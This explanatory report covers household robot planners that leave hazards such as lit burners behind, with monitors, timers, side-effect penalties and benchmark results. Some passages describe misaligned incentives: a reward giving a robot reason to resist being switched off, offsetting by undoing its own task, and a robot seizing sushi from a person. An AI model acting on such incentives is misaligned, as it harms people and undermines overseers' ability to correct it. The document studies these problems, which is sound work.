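ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another over many runs of a task, then uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. During a new run, it calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold $\theta$. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the planner's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the evidence for the risk. The planner can then turn the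 stove off before the robot leaves.

The stove example simplifies time by recording only whether the time limit has passed, not how many minutes remain. A robot that has been out of the kitchen for one minute is therefore in the same state as one that has been out for nine, and the Markov chain gives both the same probability of staying safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too few states can miss delayed effects. Adding the countdown they use for traffic rules would fix this problem but would require more states.

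ProbGuard was tested on simulated household tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the planner. When ProbGuard predicted danger, it either halted the robot or warned the planner. The table's last column gives the smallest possible share of tasks that were neither unsafe nor completed.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
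| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% |
| warn the planner | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% |

Warning the planner cut unsafe behaviour by about two-thirds, and the robot still completed four-fifths as many tasks. Halting at the same threshold was safer by this measure, but the robot finished only about one task in ten. These results cover the benchmark's household tasks in general. The stove rule is an illustration and was not scored separately.

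Halting the robot is a doubtful remedy for deferred hazards because, like a protective stop, it can leave a burner lit. The scores don't show how many of the halted robots had left something switched on. Warning the planner avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that the hazard is removed, because ProbGuard never overrides the planner's choice.

The predictions are also less certain than their two decimal places imply. Wang and colleagues built the model from 30 runs of each task, but formally guaranteeing its accuracy would have required between 530 and 100,000. Collecting that many runs in a real kitchen is impractical, but a manufacturer could combine data from many homes or use a simulator. Speed is less of an obstacle. With the probabilities calculated in advance, each ProbGuard check took under 50 milliseconds.

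A robot could use both approaches. ProbGuard can warn the planner early, when turning back to the stove takes only a few seconds, and a shield can take over if the planner does not act on the warning and the countdown nears its limit.

### What still works after the robot shuts down

A monitor or shield that runs on the robot stops when the robot does. If the battery dies or the software crashes at 18:06, the countdown stops but the burner stays on, so something outside the robot has to take over the obligation to turn it off.

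The most dependable option for a burner is a timer switch on the stove itself, because it can turn the stove off even if the robot has failed. Wang and colleagues mention switching the stove off remotely as one way to prevent a violation, but that requires a working robot to send the command. The robot can set the timer to ten minutes before it lights the burner and restart it each time it checks the pan. If the robot breaks down, the timer runs out and the stove turns off. The robot should set the timer before lighting the burner because it may fail between the two steps.

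The timer should restart only when the robot or a person has checked the stove and deliberately sends a signal. If the robot's software restarts it automatically every minute, the burner can stay on all night while the robot sits in its dock. The designer also has to choose what a timer may switch off. Cutting power to a stove ruins a meal at worst, but cutting it to a refrigerator or a medical device could create a new hazard.

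Some hazards can't be switched off. A self-latching gate also works without the robot, but no device will put a bottle of drain cleaner back in its cabinet or dry the stairs. A person has to deal with these hazards, and Wang and colleagues list asking a human for help among their remedies. The robot has to send the request while it still can, so its battery reserve should include enough charge to contact someone, wait for an answer and try a second person if the first doesn't reply.

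A separate computer in the home, such as a smart-home hub, could keep a copy of the robot's ledger. The robot would send it each new obligation and deadline, along with a regular signal that it is still running. If the signals stopped, the hub could switch off the stove and alert the resident to the remaining hazards, such as a wet patch on the stairs or drain cleaner on the bathroom floor. The hub needs its own power supply and connection, because a power cut that stops both it and the robot may leave a gas burner lit.

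## Why would a capable planner finish the task and leave the hazard?

A stove timer can catch a burner that the planner has left on, but why the planner left it on is a separate question. People who know how a stove works also leave burners on, and psychologists have studied why.

### The step after the goal

People often forget a step that comes after they have got what they wanted. *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (Byrne and Bovair, 1997) calls this a post-completion error. Its typical example is a customer who takes the cash from a bank machine and leaves the card behind. Other people leave the original in a photocopier or drive off without replacing the fuel cap. People who make these errors know the missing step and usually remember it, so better instructions would not help much.

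Byrne and Bovair attribute the error to limits on working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment. On this account, an unfinished goal helps a person remember its steps. Once the person reaches the goal, that help fades, and they can easily forget a remaining step if they have a lot else to keep in mind.

In a procedure called the Phaser Task, post-completion errors depended on both people's memory capacity and the load on their memory. The effect of extra load varied with the person's capacity, an interaction that *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, which presents a later computer model of such errors, puts at 45%. The same model reproduces a 30% effect of interruptions on post-completion errors in another task, Stock Trader. These figures show that conditions matter a great deal, but they don't measure how often people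 leave a stove on.

Only part of this explanation carries over to a robot. Turning off the burner comes after serving the soup, just as taking the card comes after taking the cash. But a robot doesn't have to forget the burner, because it can store "burner on" indefinitely. The planners in *SafetyALFRED* overlooked hazards even with a correct list of their past actions.

A customer who leaves a card behind also recognises the mistake when someone points it out. A robot that leaves the burner on may have made no mistake by the standard of its goal, in which case a more capable planner would leave the burner on more reliably.

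The best-known remedy does apply to robots. Many bank machines now have customers swipe the card, so they can't leave it behind. Similarly, the soup robot could turn the knob at 18:08, before it lifts the pan to pour. It would then do this step before reaching its goal, while it is still at the stove.

### A goal that leaves out the burner

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) presents 1,000 household activities for simulated robots. Laypeople wrote the activity definitions in a simple logical language. Each definition lists what is true at the start and what must be true at the end. In *BEHAVIOR* (2021), which introduced the language, an activity counts as successful when its goal condition is true.

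In BEHAVIOR's *cook_eggs-0*, a frying pan starts on the stove and two raw eggs start in a bowl in the refrigerator. In standard logical notation, the entire goal is

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{egg}(x) \to \text{cooked}(x)\big),$$

which means that every egg is cooked. A robot can meet it with the burner lit, the refrigerator door open and the eggs still in the pan.

The language has a predicate, `toggled_on`, for appliances that are on, but few stove tasks use it. BEHAVIOR's *stove.n.01*, the collection's page on stoves, lists about 80 tasks that involve a stove, and only three use the predicate anywhere. One of them, BEHAVIOR's *melt_white_chocolate-0*, uses it to specify that the stove is off at the start. The list also includes a task of making soup on a stove. Its definition never uses the predicate, so its goal can't require the burner to be off.

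In two other BEHAVIOR tasks, the starting conditions mention an appliance that the goal omits. In *cook_soup-0*, the microwave is off at the start, but the goal requires only cooked soup in the bowl. In *cool_cakes-0*, the oven is on at the start with a hot cake inside. The robot succeeds once the cake is on a baking sheet and no longer hot, even if the oven is still on. Under this report's definition, that oven isn't the robot's deferred hazard, because the robot didn't turn it on.

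Someone describing how to cook eggs naturally mentions only the eggs. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes three ways a household goal can treat a property: it can fix the value, allow a range, or accept any value. The egg goal is met whether the burner is on or off, probably because whoever wrote it assumed the cook would turn the burner off.

A developer could fix the egg task by adding the condition $\neg\text{toggled\_on}(\text{stove})$, but the refrigerator door, the tap, the knife and the floor would each need a condition too. This is a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence, which is that fully describing an action also requires describing everything it leaves unchanged. Nobody can list everything in a kitchen that a robot should leave alone or put back.

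### When the simulation stops

A robot in training usually practises in episodes, each a single attempt at the task. The BEHAVIOR software documentation lists `predicate_goal` and `timeout` among the conditions that can end an episode. If a developer uses `predicate_goal`, the episode ends as soon as the goal is true.

The eggs cook while the pan is on the heat, so the goal is normally met with the burner still on. The episode then ends before the robot can turn the burner off. However much the robot practises, it never experiences a successful attempt in which it does so afterwards, or one in which the burner causes a fire.

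Letting the episode continue is not enough if the score ignores what follows. RLinf's *BEHAVIOR-1K Evaluation*, a guide for a robot-training framework, reports a metric called `success_once`. Its name suggests that it records whether the robot succeeded at any point, in which case a fire ten minutes later would not change the score.

### Is it worth going back?

Suppose a designer gives a robot 1 point for serving soup and subtracts 0.01 for every step, so that it finishes quickly. Serving takes 30 steps. Going back to turn off the burner first would take another 20 steps and lower its score by 0.2 points.

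Suppose a burner left on has a 1% chance of causing harm, and the designer counts that harm as a loss of 50 points. The expected loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points. All these numbers are invented.

| What the robot does | Score when the soup is served | Expected later harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the burner on | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| goes back to turn it off | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| turns it off before leaving the stove, in one step | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

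If the episode ends when the soup is served, the robot learns only from the first column of numbers, and leaving the burner on is the best choice, better even than taking a single step to turn it off before leaving. If the later harm counts, leaving the burner on is the worst of the three choices.

In general, with harm of probability $p$ and cost $H$, and a return trip of $n$ steps at cost $c$ each, going back is worthwhile when

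$$pH > cn.$$

Here 0.5 is greater than 0.2, so the robot should go back. If the harm is rated at 50, going back is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.4%. Turning the knob while still at the stove is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.02%. The designer can therefore rely on a much rougher estimate of the danger if the robot cleans up early.

A longer episode may not be enough, because training methods usually discount the future, multiplying a reward or penalty by a factor $\gamma$, slightly less than 1, for every step of delay. Suppose each step lasts five seconds and $\gamma$ is 0.996. On the soup evening, the cloth caught fire 40 minutes, or 480 steps, after the soup was served. The harm counts for only $0.996^{480}$, or about 15%, of its full value, so the expected penalty falls from 0.5 to about 0.07. Going back loses 0.2 points, so once again a robot that has already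 left the stove does better by leaving the burner on. Turning the knob before leaving loses only 0.01 points and is still worthwhile.

This calculation applies to planners that learn from rewards or search for the highest-scoring plan. A language model given an instruction in words may never calculate such a score. Its instruction can still have the same gap, since "make soup" doesn't mention the burner. But the model could also fail because it doesn't detect the burner in an image or loses track of a long task. The goal test gives a planner no reason to turn the burner off, but that may not be why a particular language model leaves it on.

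### Charging the robot for side effects

If a designer can't list every hazard, another approach is to charge the robot for unnecessary changes of any kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step. The penalty compares the current state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, such as the home as it would be if the robot had done nothing:

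$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $s$ to $x$. $R$ is 1 if the robot is already there, $\gamma^n$ if getting there takes $n$ steps, and 0 if it is impossible. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a second vase raises the penalty further.

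This formula penalizes a lit burner only slightly, because the robot can still turn it off. If returning the kitchen to its earlier state takes 20 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the reachability of that state falls only from 1 to about 0.82. The penalty becomes large when the kitchen is on fire, too late to prevent the fire. The formula also barely penalizes leaving the bottle of drain cleaner on the floor, where a toddler can find it, because the robot can pick it up as easily from there as from a shelf and its own options barely change.

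*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures lost options differently. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of other goals and calculates how well the robot could pursue each one after an action and after doing nothing. It penalises any difference, including gains, so that the robot can't benefit from making itself hard to switch off. The other goals can be random, and in one set of tests in small grid worlds, five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

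A third proposal comes closer to what a household needs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding a robot for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards. The next task starts in whatever state the last one left behind. A robot that burns down the kitchen can't cook tomorrow, so the fire reduces today's reward, as long as the robot can predict it.

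This reward can also make a robot interfere with people. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and a robot rewarded for keeping its options open takes the sushi away before the person can eat it. To prevent this, the team ignores future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the vase test, the robot can break a vase in its path. In the other tests, it can push boxes into places where it can't retrieve them.

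| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| for future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| for future tasks, ignoring those lost anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| the same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method avoided every unwanted action, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three boxes but still left about one of them stuck per episode. A kitchen contains far more than three objects, so the results are better evidence for the idea than for using it in a home.

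### The open door and the vase

All these methods need a baseline, and delayed harm makes it hard to choose one. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase.

One way to penalize side effects is to compare the home with how it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. If the robot has already opened a door and leaving it open will break a vase, skipping the next action still leaves the door open. The baseline therefore includes the broken vase, and the robot receives no penalty for walking away. Similarly, once the robot has lit a burner, the baseline includes the lit burner.

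A designer can try to fix this by simulating what would happen if the robot took an action and then did nothing more. If leaving a door open would break a vase, the robot incurs a penalty for opening the door. But it incurs this penalty whether or not it later closes the door, so it still has no reason to close it. Similarly, the robot would be penalized for a fire every time it turned on a burner to cook, even if it always turned the burner off. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, compare this to judging a jump without letting the robot plan its landing. They suggest simulating what the robot would do next instead.

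The simulation also has to run long enough to reach the hazard. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested looked ahead to the ninth time step. With five-second steps, that would be 45 seconds, far short of the 48 minutes between lighting the burner and the fire on the soup evening. A version of their agent that didn't simulate the future failed a test in which the consequence came only two steps later.

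The alternative is to compare the home with what it would be like if the robot had never acted. In that home the door is closed, the vase is intact, and the burner is off, so the robot has a reason to close the door and turn off the burner.

This baseline can also reward the robot for undoing its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A household robot with the same incentives might latch an open pool gate, collect its reward and then unlatch the gate.

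| Baseline | Reason to turn off the burner later? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| the home when the robot started | yes | the robot may interfere with changes that other people make |
| the home if the robot had never acted | yes | the robot may undo the task itself |
| the home if the robot had skipped its latest action | no | an earlier mistake becomes normal |

Whether a robot should undo an action depends on why it took that action. If it opened a door only to get to the shop, it should close the door afterward. If its task was to take a vase off a conveyor belt, it shouldn't put the vase back. A robot that has finished making soup should turn off the burner, but one making stock that has to simmer for three hours should leave it on for that time because the simmering is part of the task.

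Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest letting the robot undo things but rewarding it in every state where the task remains done. A robot that put the vase back would then lose more than it gained. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. The reward for a completed state could outweigh the harm of a side effect in that state. Some tasks have no clear completed state. And a robot that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose instead using a map of causes and effects to stop the robot from undoing the consequences of its goal while letting it undo everything else.

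Whether a robot should undo a change also depends on how old the change is. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, argues that undoing a recent action, such as closing a door, is often desirable, but that reversing an old change can do serious harm because people may have come to rely on it. For example, if the resident has since put their own pan on the burner, the robot should ask before turning the burner off.

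### How strong should the penalty be?

Even with a good baseline, the designer has to choose the penalty's weight. If it is too low, the robot ignores side effects, and if it is too high, the robot does nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed stages could go straight from a robot that won't cook to one that cooks dangerously. In tests by Turner and colleagues, agents never reached the goal once the weight rose above 1.

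The size of a change is also a poor guide to its danger. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that minimises the total mass of its waste and ends up producing a small amount of something toxic. In a home, moving every cushion in the living room is a bigger change than leaving one bottle of drain cleaner on the floor. A designer can give dangerous changes more weight, but that requires knowing which ones are dangerous, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

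*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one of these penalties, attainable utility preservation, as part of work on supervising AI systems. The version it describes still has the features that cause trouble with a burner: the designer chooses a baseline action and a set of other goals, and the weight of the penalty stays fixed.

If a designer can name a hazard, penalizing it directly is simpler. In the soup example, subtracting 0.5 points for leaving a burner on and unattended at the end of the task would make turning it off the better choice, and the designer would not need to simulate a fire. General penalties are most useful for hazards nobody thought to list, such as when the robot moves a handbag containing tablets to a low chair. But the robot can easily move the bag back, so the penalty will be small unless the robot can predict that a child will open it.

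## How often do robot planners leave hazards behind in tests?

In simulated tests, the best planners left a hazard behind about one time in ten, whether the testers counted individual hazards or whole tasks. Weaker planners did so several times as often. These figures come from only a few tests, because many robot-safety tests give the planner a dangerous order and check only whether it refuses.

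### Precautions and clean-up

Lu, Chen and colleagues, some of whom later built HomeGuard, designed the most direct test, *IS-Bench* (2025). They added safety conditions to household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, whose egg-cooking goal doesn't mention the burner. The test has 161 scenarios with 388 risks. At each step, the planner gets views of the room from five fixed cameras and a list of its past actions, then picks one of 18 skills, such as opening a cupboard or switching on a stove.

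Each risk has an action that triggers it. A precaution must hold before that action. For example, there must be no oil bottle on the stove when the robot lights it. A clean-up condition must become true after the action, such as the stove being off after use, and the robot can meet it at any later step. Clean-up conditions make up 75.8% of the risks and precautions 24.2%.

The table gives results for five of the 16 models. All of their prompts included a general reminder to consider hazards. The last two columns count only conditions that the robot's own actions triggered.

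| Model | Tasks done | Tasks done safely | Precautions met | Clean-up conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.6% | 8.6% | 17.4% | 36.5% |

GPT-4o broke at least one safety condition in almost six out of ten of the tasks it completed. Most of the conditions it broke were precautions, so this figure doesn't measure how often it left burners on. It left about one in five clean-up conditions unmet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left about one in ten.

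Lu and colleagues suggest that clean-up is easier than taking precautions because the planner can work out what is needed from its list of past actions. If the list includes "switch on stove" and no later step to switch it off, the stove is still on. To take a precaution, the planner has to spot a hazard, such as an oil bottle, in a picture. In a follow-up experiment, adding a written description of the room's starting layout helped with precautions more than with clean-up.

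The scores have two limits. The proprietary models' percentages fit a total of 80 tasks rather than 161, and if there were only 80, a single task would move a score by 1.25 points. The robots' most common skills were also opening, placing and closing, so many of the clean-up conditions probably concern doors. Gemini's 90.5% therefore doesn't measure how well it deals with burners in particular.

### When the planner knows the rules

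Lu and colleagues also tried two stronger prompts. One told the planner to list the risks first and then plan around them. The other gave it the exact conditions the test would check. No household robot will receive such a complete list, but results from the second prompt show how much of the problem comes from not giving the planner the rules.

When planners listed the risks first, they became more careful but completed fewer tasks. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%, while the share of tasks it completed safely stayed at 33.8%. That share rose to 67.5% when the prompt included the exact safety conditions. The team concludes that the planners' main difficulty is noticing risks.

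That conclusion fits precautions much better than clean-up, as a little arithmetic on the published scores shows. Let $P$ be the share of triggered precautions that a planner met, $C$ the share of clean-up conditions, and $R$ the share of all conditions. If $w$ is the proportion of triggered conditions that were precautions, then

$$R = wP + (1-w)C, \quad\text{so}\quad w = \frac{C-R}{C-P}.$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro with the general reminder, $R$ is 73.5% and $w$ is 0.28. Out of every 100 triggered conditions, about 28 were precautions and 72 were clean-up conditions. The model missed about 20 of the precautions and 7 of the clean-up conditions. The table shows the same calculation for three models and all three prompts.

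| Missed per 100 triggered conditions | General reminder | List the risks first | Exact conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: precautions | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: clean-up | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4o: precautions | 26 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: clean-up | 13 | 14 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: precautions | 22 | 14 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: clean-up | 13 | 12 | 10 |

Once the planners had the rules, they missed almost no precautions. Their clean-up failures fell much less, and Gemini's did not fall at all. The right-hand column is based on only about ten misses per model, but the pattern is the same for all three.

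Robots getting stuck halfway through a task with the stove on could explain some of these failures, but it explains little for Gemini. Gemini met every precaution in this setting, so any task it completed unsafely must have involved a clean-up failure. It completed 66.25% of tasks, and 58.75% safely. The 7.5% difference is six tasks out of 80 in which Gemini did the job but left the hazard behind, even though the rule was in its prompt.

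*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with newer models and no cameras. The planners received a complete written description of a home with about 96 objects and wrote the whole plan in one go. The 243 tasks include boiling a potato and making breakfast. Each scene has an average of 12 potential hazards, about five that can arise during the task and seven that can remain after it. A text-based simulator checks every action, then checks the final state for stoves, sinks and microwaves left on and doors left open.

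The planners first worked from ordinary example plans. In the fullest version of the test, they received examples of safe plans and safety guidelines, then reviewed and revised their own plans.

| Model | Help with safety | Tasks done | Tasks with no hazard | Tasks done with no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 93.4% | 37.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | full | 90.1% | 84.8% | 78.2% |
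| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 82.3% | 31.3% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | full | 78.6% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 83.1% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | full | 60.9% | 70.0% | 48.2% |

With full help, 62% of Gemini's unsafe tasks were unsafe because of a hazard left behind. The average across all nine models was 19%, and another 14% of unsafe tasks had hazards both during and after the work. Farag and colleagues infer that Gemini avoids dangerous steps well but reasons less reliably about the final state.

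Gemini does not seem to leave hazards behind more often than the other models, though. It was unsafe in only 15% of tasks, and 62% of those is about 9% of all its tasks. For the average model, the figure is between 7% and 13%, depending on whether tasks with both kinds of hazard are counted. Gemini's 62% is high because it avoided most of the other mistakes. A robot that fails to light the stove also can't leave it on, so the comparison makes weak planners look safer than they are.

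The wording of the help given to the planner may partly explain this. The guidelines cover keeping things in clean and suitable places, avoiding places where they could catch fire, and checking that surfaces and appliances are suitable. They don't mention switching anything off or shutting a door. The review prompt is about whether any action in the plan could cause a hazard, but a burner left on is a missing action. This explanation is a guess, since the example plans may have filled the gap, but it would be easy to test.

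The 62% also covers hazards of very different severity. CAPSafe rates a stove left on as severe and an open cupboard as low, but an inspector who finds either one marks the task unsafe.

### Training planners to clean up

A developer can also train the planner instead of prompting it. Huang and colleagues, whose simulated cook left the stove on, did this in a framework they call Safe-BeAl. They count a plan as safe if each action is safe when the robot takes it and the final state is safe too:

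$$\text{safe} = \Big(\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} c_{\text{proc}}(a_i, s_{i-1})\Big) \land c_{\text{term}}(s_n)$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th action, $s_{i-1}$ is the state before it and $s_n$ is the final state. A robot that pours cleaner straight onto the floor breaks the process constraint $c_{\text{proc}}$, because the floor becomes slippery at once. Leaving the stove on breaks the termination constraint $c_{\text{term}}$, which applies to the final state.

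The team collected mistakes that planners had made in two simulators. Language models playing roles such as firefighter and parent then used these as examples to invent more tasks, 2,027 in all. Across the planners tested, termination violations were far more common than process violations.

In a preliminary experiment, human judges found hazards in 16.3% of GPT-4's plans for one set of tasks, and in 11.6% when the prompt included safety instructions. GPT-4's reported confidence in the steps of the unsafe plans averaged about 90%, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would have missed most of those plans.

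The training method, Safe-Align, uses pairs of action sequences for the same task, one safe and one unsafe. The two usually begin identically. For the soup task, a pair might share every step up to serving, after which only the safe sequence turns the burner off. If the sequences share their first $k$ actions, the method scores a sequence $y$ as

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\Big(\mu\sum_{i\le k}\log \pi(a_i) + \sum_{i>k}\log \pi(a_i)\Big),$$

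where $\pi(a_i)$ is the probability that the planner gives to action $a_i$ after the earlier ones, $|y|$ is the number of actions and $\beta$ sets the scale. The weight $\mu$ is between 0 and 1, so the shared opening counts for less. Training raises the safe sequence's score relative to the unsafe one's, which concentrates the learning on the point where the robot either turns the knob or doesn't.

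| Planner | Tasks done | Completed tasks that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with example plans | 66.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on household experience | 69.9% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with Safe-Align | 69.4% | 98.6% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 199 tasks, in which the three planners would have left 22, 8 and 2 completed tasks unsafe. Ordinary training on household tasks therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and the paired sequences account for the rest. The figures combine both kinds of constraint, but the team reports that Safe-Align reduced violations of each.

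The gain was smaller on the 2,027 invented tasks. GPT-4's plans were safe in 82.5% of them. The Safe-Align model's plans were safe in 86.0%, so about one in seven was still unsafe. The Safe-Align model may have done better on the 199 tasks because its training pairs came from the same collection of household activities.

### Why two of the tests seem to disagree

In IS-Bench, Lu and colleagues found that planners met a larger share of the clean-up conditions than of the precautions. Huang and colleagues counted violations instead, and found more hazards in the final state than along the way. Both findings can be true, because in a test with three times as many clean-up conditions, planners can have a higher success rate for clean-up and also more clean-up failures.

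This happens within IS-Bench itself. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini missed 23 precautions and 33 clean-up conditions per 100 triggered, although it was far better at clean-up in percentage terms. Llama 3.2 90B missed 22 and 47, respectively. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed more precautions than clean-up conditions by either measure, so scoring can't fully explain the results.

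| Difference | IS-Bench | Safe-BeAl | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | share of triggered conditions met | number of violations | tested: it reverses the result for some weaker models in IS-Bench |
| Models | 16 models that accept images | GPT-4 and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | partly tested: clean-up failures dominate for several weaker models, but no model took both tests |
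| Inputs | pictures and a list of past actions | text | partly tested: adding text to IS-Bench helped most with precautions |
| Hazards | conditions triggered by the robot, some involving objects planted to cause trouble | tasks modelled on planners' past mistakes, with hazards read off the final state | conjecture |

Farag and colleagues provide a counterexample to the explanation based on inputs. They also used text only, but two-thirds of their unsafe tasks had hazards during the work and none afterwards. The choice of hazards remains a serious possibility. A set of tasks built from planners' past mistakes will include many open refrigerators if planners often leave refrigerators open. A check of the final state may also count hazards that were there before the robot started. Settling the matter would require running the same planner on both sets of tasks with the same scoring rule.

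### Checking "if on, then eventually off"

Zhan and colleagues wrote the rule that a stove that is on must eventually be turned off as $\mathbf{G}(\text{on} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{off})$ and checked it with a program. The 2026 version of their framework, SENTINEL, tests a model at three stages: translating safety rules into temporal logic, writing a plan, and carrying out actions in a simulator.

GPT-5.5's plans were safe 89.9% of the time, but only 67.3% of its simulated runs were. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 91.9% and 55.0%. These drops can't be attributed only to the step from plan to action, because the tasks were different. The plans were for chores in VirtualHome, while the runs took place in 211 scenes in another simulator, AI2-THOR, with additional physical rules such as keeping a lit candle half a metre from anything flammable. Task length also mattered. An earlier model,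 GPT-5, was safe in 86.4% of runs on short tasks but only 10.3% on long ones.

None of these percentages is for the "eventually off" rule alone. The closest figures are for translating rules. GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of ordering rules, a group that includes "eventually", "next" and "until", but only 36.7% of invariants. Claude Sonnet 4's figures were 96.8% and 74.4%. The team adds that models often translate an ordering rule correctly and then write a plan that breaks it, but gives no rate, so we don't know how often a planner that translates "eventually off" correctly still leaves the stove on.

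The rule is hard to score because it can conflict with a task's goal. In one published prompt, the task is to cook some food, and the goal requires the oven to be on at the end with a pan on top. The safety rules in the same prompt require an oven that is on to be turned off eventually. On a finite trace, the oven must therefore be off in the last state, so no plan can satisfy both the goal and the rule unless the checker is lenient about how the trace ends.

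Putting the rules in the prompt had mixed results once the models had to act. The share of runs that were both successful and safe rose from 22.9% to 30.8% for GPT-5 but fell for the other three models, dropping from 19.6% to 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Specific feedback worked better. When Claude Opus 4.7 was told exactly where it had broken a rule before each of up to three revisions, its rate of safe success rose by 14.6 percentage points. The gain was 8.5 points when a second copy of the model judged the runs and gave the feedback instead. In nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, the judge either missed the problem or named the wrong fault, which is a good reason to distrust hazard counts that rely on a language model's opinion.

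The candle tasks come closest to a deferred hazard. The robot had to pick up a lit candle in a bathroom and set it down somewhere else, often near towels or toilet paper. GPT-5 made 100 attempts at 20 such tasks, and none was both successful and safe. The team then added a simple shield that put the candle out whenever something flammable came into view. The shield worked when the towel was in front of the robot, but most of the tasks still failed because the towel was out of view or the robot broke another rule. Putting the candle out would also make the task pointless if somebody wanted the candle for light.

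### The newest models

The planners in these clean-up tests are no longer the strongest available. Chang and colleagues tested several late-2026 models, but the hazardous tasks in their tests cannot be completed safely, so the only safe response is to refuse.

| Model | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm | Caused harm when only the picture showed the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
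| Claude Fable 5.2 | 72.2% | 26.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 72.2% | 23.8% | 37.3% |

An episode ends as soon as objects are in a dangerous arrangement, so a robot that puts medicine beside a baby has no chance to take it away. The scores therefore don't measure whether these models would remove the hazards they create.

In harmful episodes where a baby or a kitten was at risk, the models' written reasoning missed the victim or the danger only 15–17% of the time. The share was 70.0% when no living being was at risk in the scene, as with a lit burner or medicine next to food. This result bears on deferred hazards because a robot that leaves a burner on or a bottle out usually does so with nobody nearby, which is when the models' reasoning was most likely to miss the danger.

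Research on safeguards can also leave out clean-up. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that judges whether a planner's next action is safe. It evaluates the model on only the 59 IS-Bench tasks with conditions that apply before an action, and omits the conditions on the final state. This suits a guard that judges actions one at a time, because leaving a burner on is not an action. But the planner must declare that it has finished, and a guard could treat that declaration as an action and reject it while the stove is on.

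### What a simulated kitchen leaves out

In all of these tests, the simulation stops when the task ends, and a program inspects the final state. A robot therefore passes if it turns the burner off in its last step, however late that is. Zhan and colleagues would have liked to add deadlines, but they write that current household simulators lack the accurate timing and event scheduling this requires.

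These tests also leave out heat or model it unrealistically. In CAPSafe, an appliance that gives off heat returns to room temperature the moment the robot switches it off, so the test can't include a coil that is off but still hot. Objects in Chang and colleagues' scenes have no temperature. Their program checks whether a tissue box is resting on a lit burner, but it doesn't simulate burning.

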